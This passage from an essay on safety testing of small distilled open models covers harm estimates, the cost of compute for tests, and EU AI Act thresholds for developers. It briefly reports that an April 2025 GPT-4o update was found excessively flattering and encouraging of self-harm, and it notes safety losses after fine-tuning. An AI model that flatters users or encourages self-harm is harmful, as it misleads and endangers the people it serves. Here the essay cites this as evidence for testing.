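where U is the number of users, q the number of risky questions each asks per year, e the share of answers that are dangerously wrong, and a the share of those that people act on.

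Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people each ask five such questions a year, 2% of the answers are dangerously wrong, and people act on one in 20 of those. That makes 500 cases a year. A more capable model with half the error rate would cause 250. Here lower capability increases the harm, contrary to the second premise.

Distilled models can also have faults that matter for ordinary advice, such as a tendency to answer questions they lack the knowledge to answer. Even the weakest of them may have many users. Of the six distilled R1 models in China Unicom's test, the 1.5B model had the highest rate of harmful answers, and it was also the second most common model on the exposed Ollama servers.

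A company that supervises its model can limit the damage from a fault by spotting it and replacing the model. Casper and colleagues recall that after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found the model excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month. GPT-4o is a large hosted model, so the case isn't evidence that small student models encourage self-harm.

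An agent's risk depends heavily on what its owner allows it to do. A 4B model with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones, and it may make such mistakes more often than a larger model because it is less capable. Parameter count doesn't measure how bad the worst outcome could be, which depends on whether the agent can reach a scratch folder or a company's customer records.

The same formula is a reason to require little testing from most hobbyists. If the 44 monthly downloads of Jackrong's model meant 44 users with the same habits and error rate as in the example above, the expected harm would be about 0.2 cases a year. The effort to prevent everyday harm should therefore depend more on a model's number of users than on its number of parameters.

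### Whether people could get the same help elsewhere

A new small model often brings an existing level of ability to more people. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and by August a 27B model had matched its index score. People could then get that level of general ability from an open model on a good gaming graphics card, where before they had to own or rent a server.

As with the models distilled from R1, the difference hardly matters to a well-funded attacker. It matters more to someone who can't afford a server or doesn't want a hosting company to keep records.

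Wider access also has benefits. The Decoder reports that AISI calls open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also says they let users keep their data private, adapt the model, cut costs and rely on something that no provider can change or shut down. AISI says the risk and the benefits need to be balanced. The benefits are especially valuable to schools, clinics and small firms that can't afford a server, and they are good reasons to keep small models available. They don't justify less testing, because a clinic that wants privacy also wants to know how the model answers patients.

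### A basic test costs little compared with training

Skilled testers are certainly scarce, but a short automatic test mainly needs computing time. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a 4B model on 4,000 reasoning traces of at most 16,000 tokens each. That is at most 64 million tokens. A common approximation for training is six operations per parameter per token, two to process the text and four to adjust the parameters:

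$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \times (6.4 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

Suppose the hobbyist tests the fine-tuned model on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, with five responses to each because refusals can vary between runs. At an average of 2,000 tokens per response, the test produces 10 million tokens. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10¹⁶ operations in total. Reading them with an 8B judge model takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷. Together, the two steps take about 16% of the computation used for fine-tuning.

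The test takes longer than this comparison suggests, because a graphics card is less efficient when it generates one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, 10 million tokens take about 28 hours, though software that generates many responses at once could shorten this a lot. The wait is a nuisance for someone with one card but not a serious obstacle for a company.

The scarcity argument is much stronger for work that computers can't yet do well. Red-teamers, doctors who can judge medical answers, and speakers of less-studied languages can examine only a small share of new models. It makes sense to reserve their time for models with unusual capabilities or many users.

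### European law rarely requires a test

The EU decides which developers have to test mainly by how much computation they used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, unless its abilities are unusually narrow. The Commission describes this amount as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a lot of data. At roughly six operations per parameter per training token, a 4B model reaches the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, so a model small enough to run on a laptop can still fall within the rules.

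A model can be covered by the EU AI Act without its developer having to test it for safety. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act requires adversarial testing only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A 32B model would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach that level.

| Developer | Main duties | Adversarial testing required |
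|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | No |
| Provider of a free and open-source model | Copyright policy, summary of training data | No |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | All the duties of a general-purpose provider, plus risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | Yes |
| Modifier using up to one-third of the original computation | No provider duties | No |
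| Modifier using more than one-third | Documentation of the changes and new training data | No, unless the result has systemic risk |

The open-source exemptions apply only if the developer doesn't charge for the model and publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. In principle, that could cover a small model with a very large number of users.

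The one-third rule leaves out almost everyone who distils a small model from an existing one. For an original model at the 10²³ line, one-third is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 22,000 times the hobbyist's 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Three passes over the data would still leave the hobbyist about 7,000 times below the one-third threshold. Generating all the traces with a teacher that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as R1 does, would add only about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

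Even DeepSeek's much larger distillation would fall below the lowest threshold. Three passes over its 4.3 billion tokens of samples would take about 5.4 × 10²¹ operations for the 70B student, about one-sixth of that threshold. The real threshold for a 70B starting model is probably far higher because Meta used more computation to train it.

The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. If Alibaba fine-tunes its own Qwen model, the result counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, and Alibaba's existing duties continue. If a hobbyist fine-tunes the same model, Alibaba remains responsible for documenting the original and the hobbyist has no duties as a provider, so neither has to test the fine-tuned model.

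Training computation is a particularly poor guide to a distilled model's capabilities, because the student gains skills from a teacher whose training may have used thousands of times more computation than the student's fine-tuning. The Commission itself calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and leaves room to use benchmarks in future. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that some institutions quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open models by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets. Training computation also doesn't measure losses of safety, such as OpenThinker-7B's.

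The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Qwen2.5, have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. They also don't cover liability, so a company that sells advice from an untested model could still face a claim under other laws.

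### The case against burdening small developers

The Commission deliberately set a high threshold for modifiers. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and shouldn't be "unduly burdened" for a small modification. Hiring a required red team would cost a hobbyist far more than the fine-tuning did. Some hobbyists would stop publishing, and others might publish anonymously without documentation. Large companies could afford the testing, so the rule would favour them over smaller competitors.

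Contract terms may add to the difficulty. 日本時事新聞 reports that since 20 November, OpenAI's usage policy has banned using its models to create training data, grade outputs or select data when the aim is to build a substitute for OpenAI's own AI. An ordinary safety test may well be allowed. But many published tests and repairs of models distilled from R1 used OpenAI models as judges or teachers, and a small developer without a lawyer may not know which uses are banned. Open judge models avoid the problem, though a developer would need to check their accuracy.

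These are strong objections to requiring everyone who uploads a model to red-team it, but much weaker objections to asking publishers to report a short automatic test or say that they ran none, as Gogeta70 did in a few words.

A duty to test based on the number of users would fit everyday harm better than one based on computation. But nobody knows how popular a model will be until people have downloaded it, and by then its publisher can't recall the copies. A hosting platform could test a hobbyist's model once it passed a set number of downloads, early enough to warn most later users. A company such as DeepSeek can expect a large audience from the first day, so it should run the test before release.
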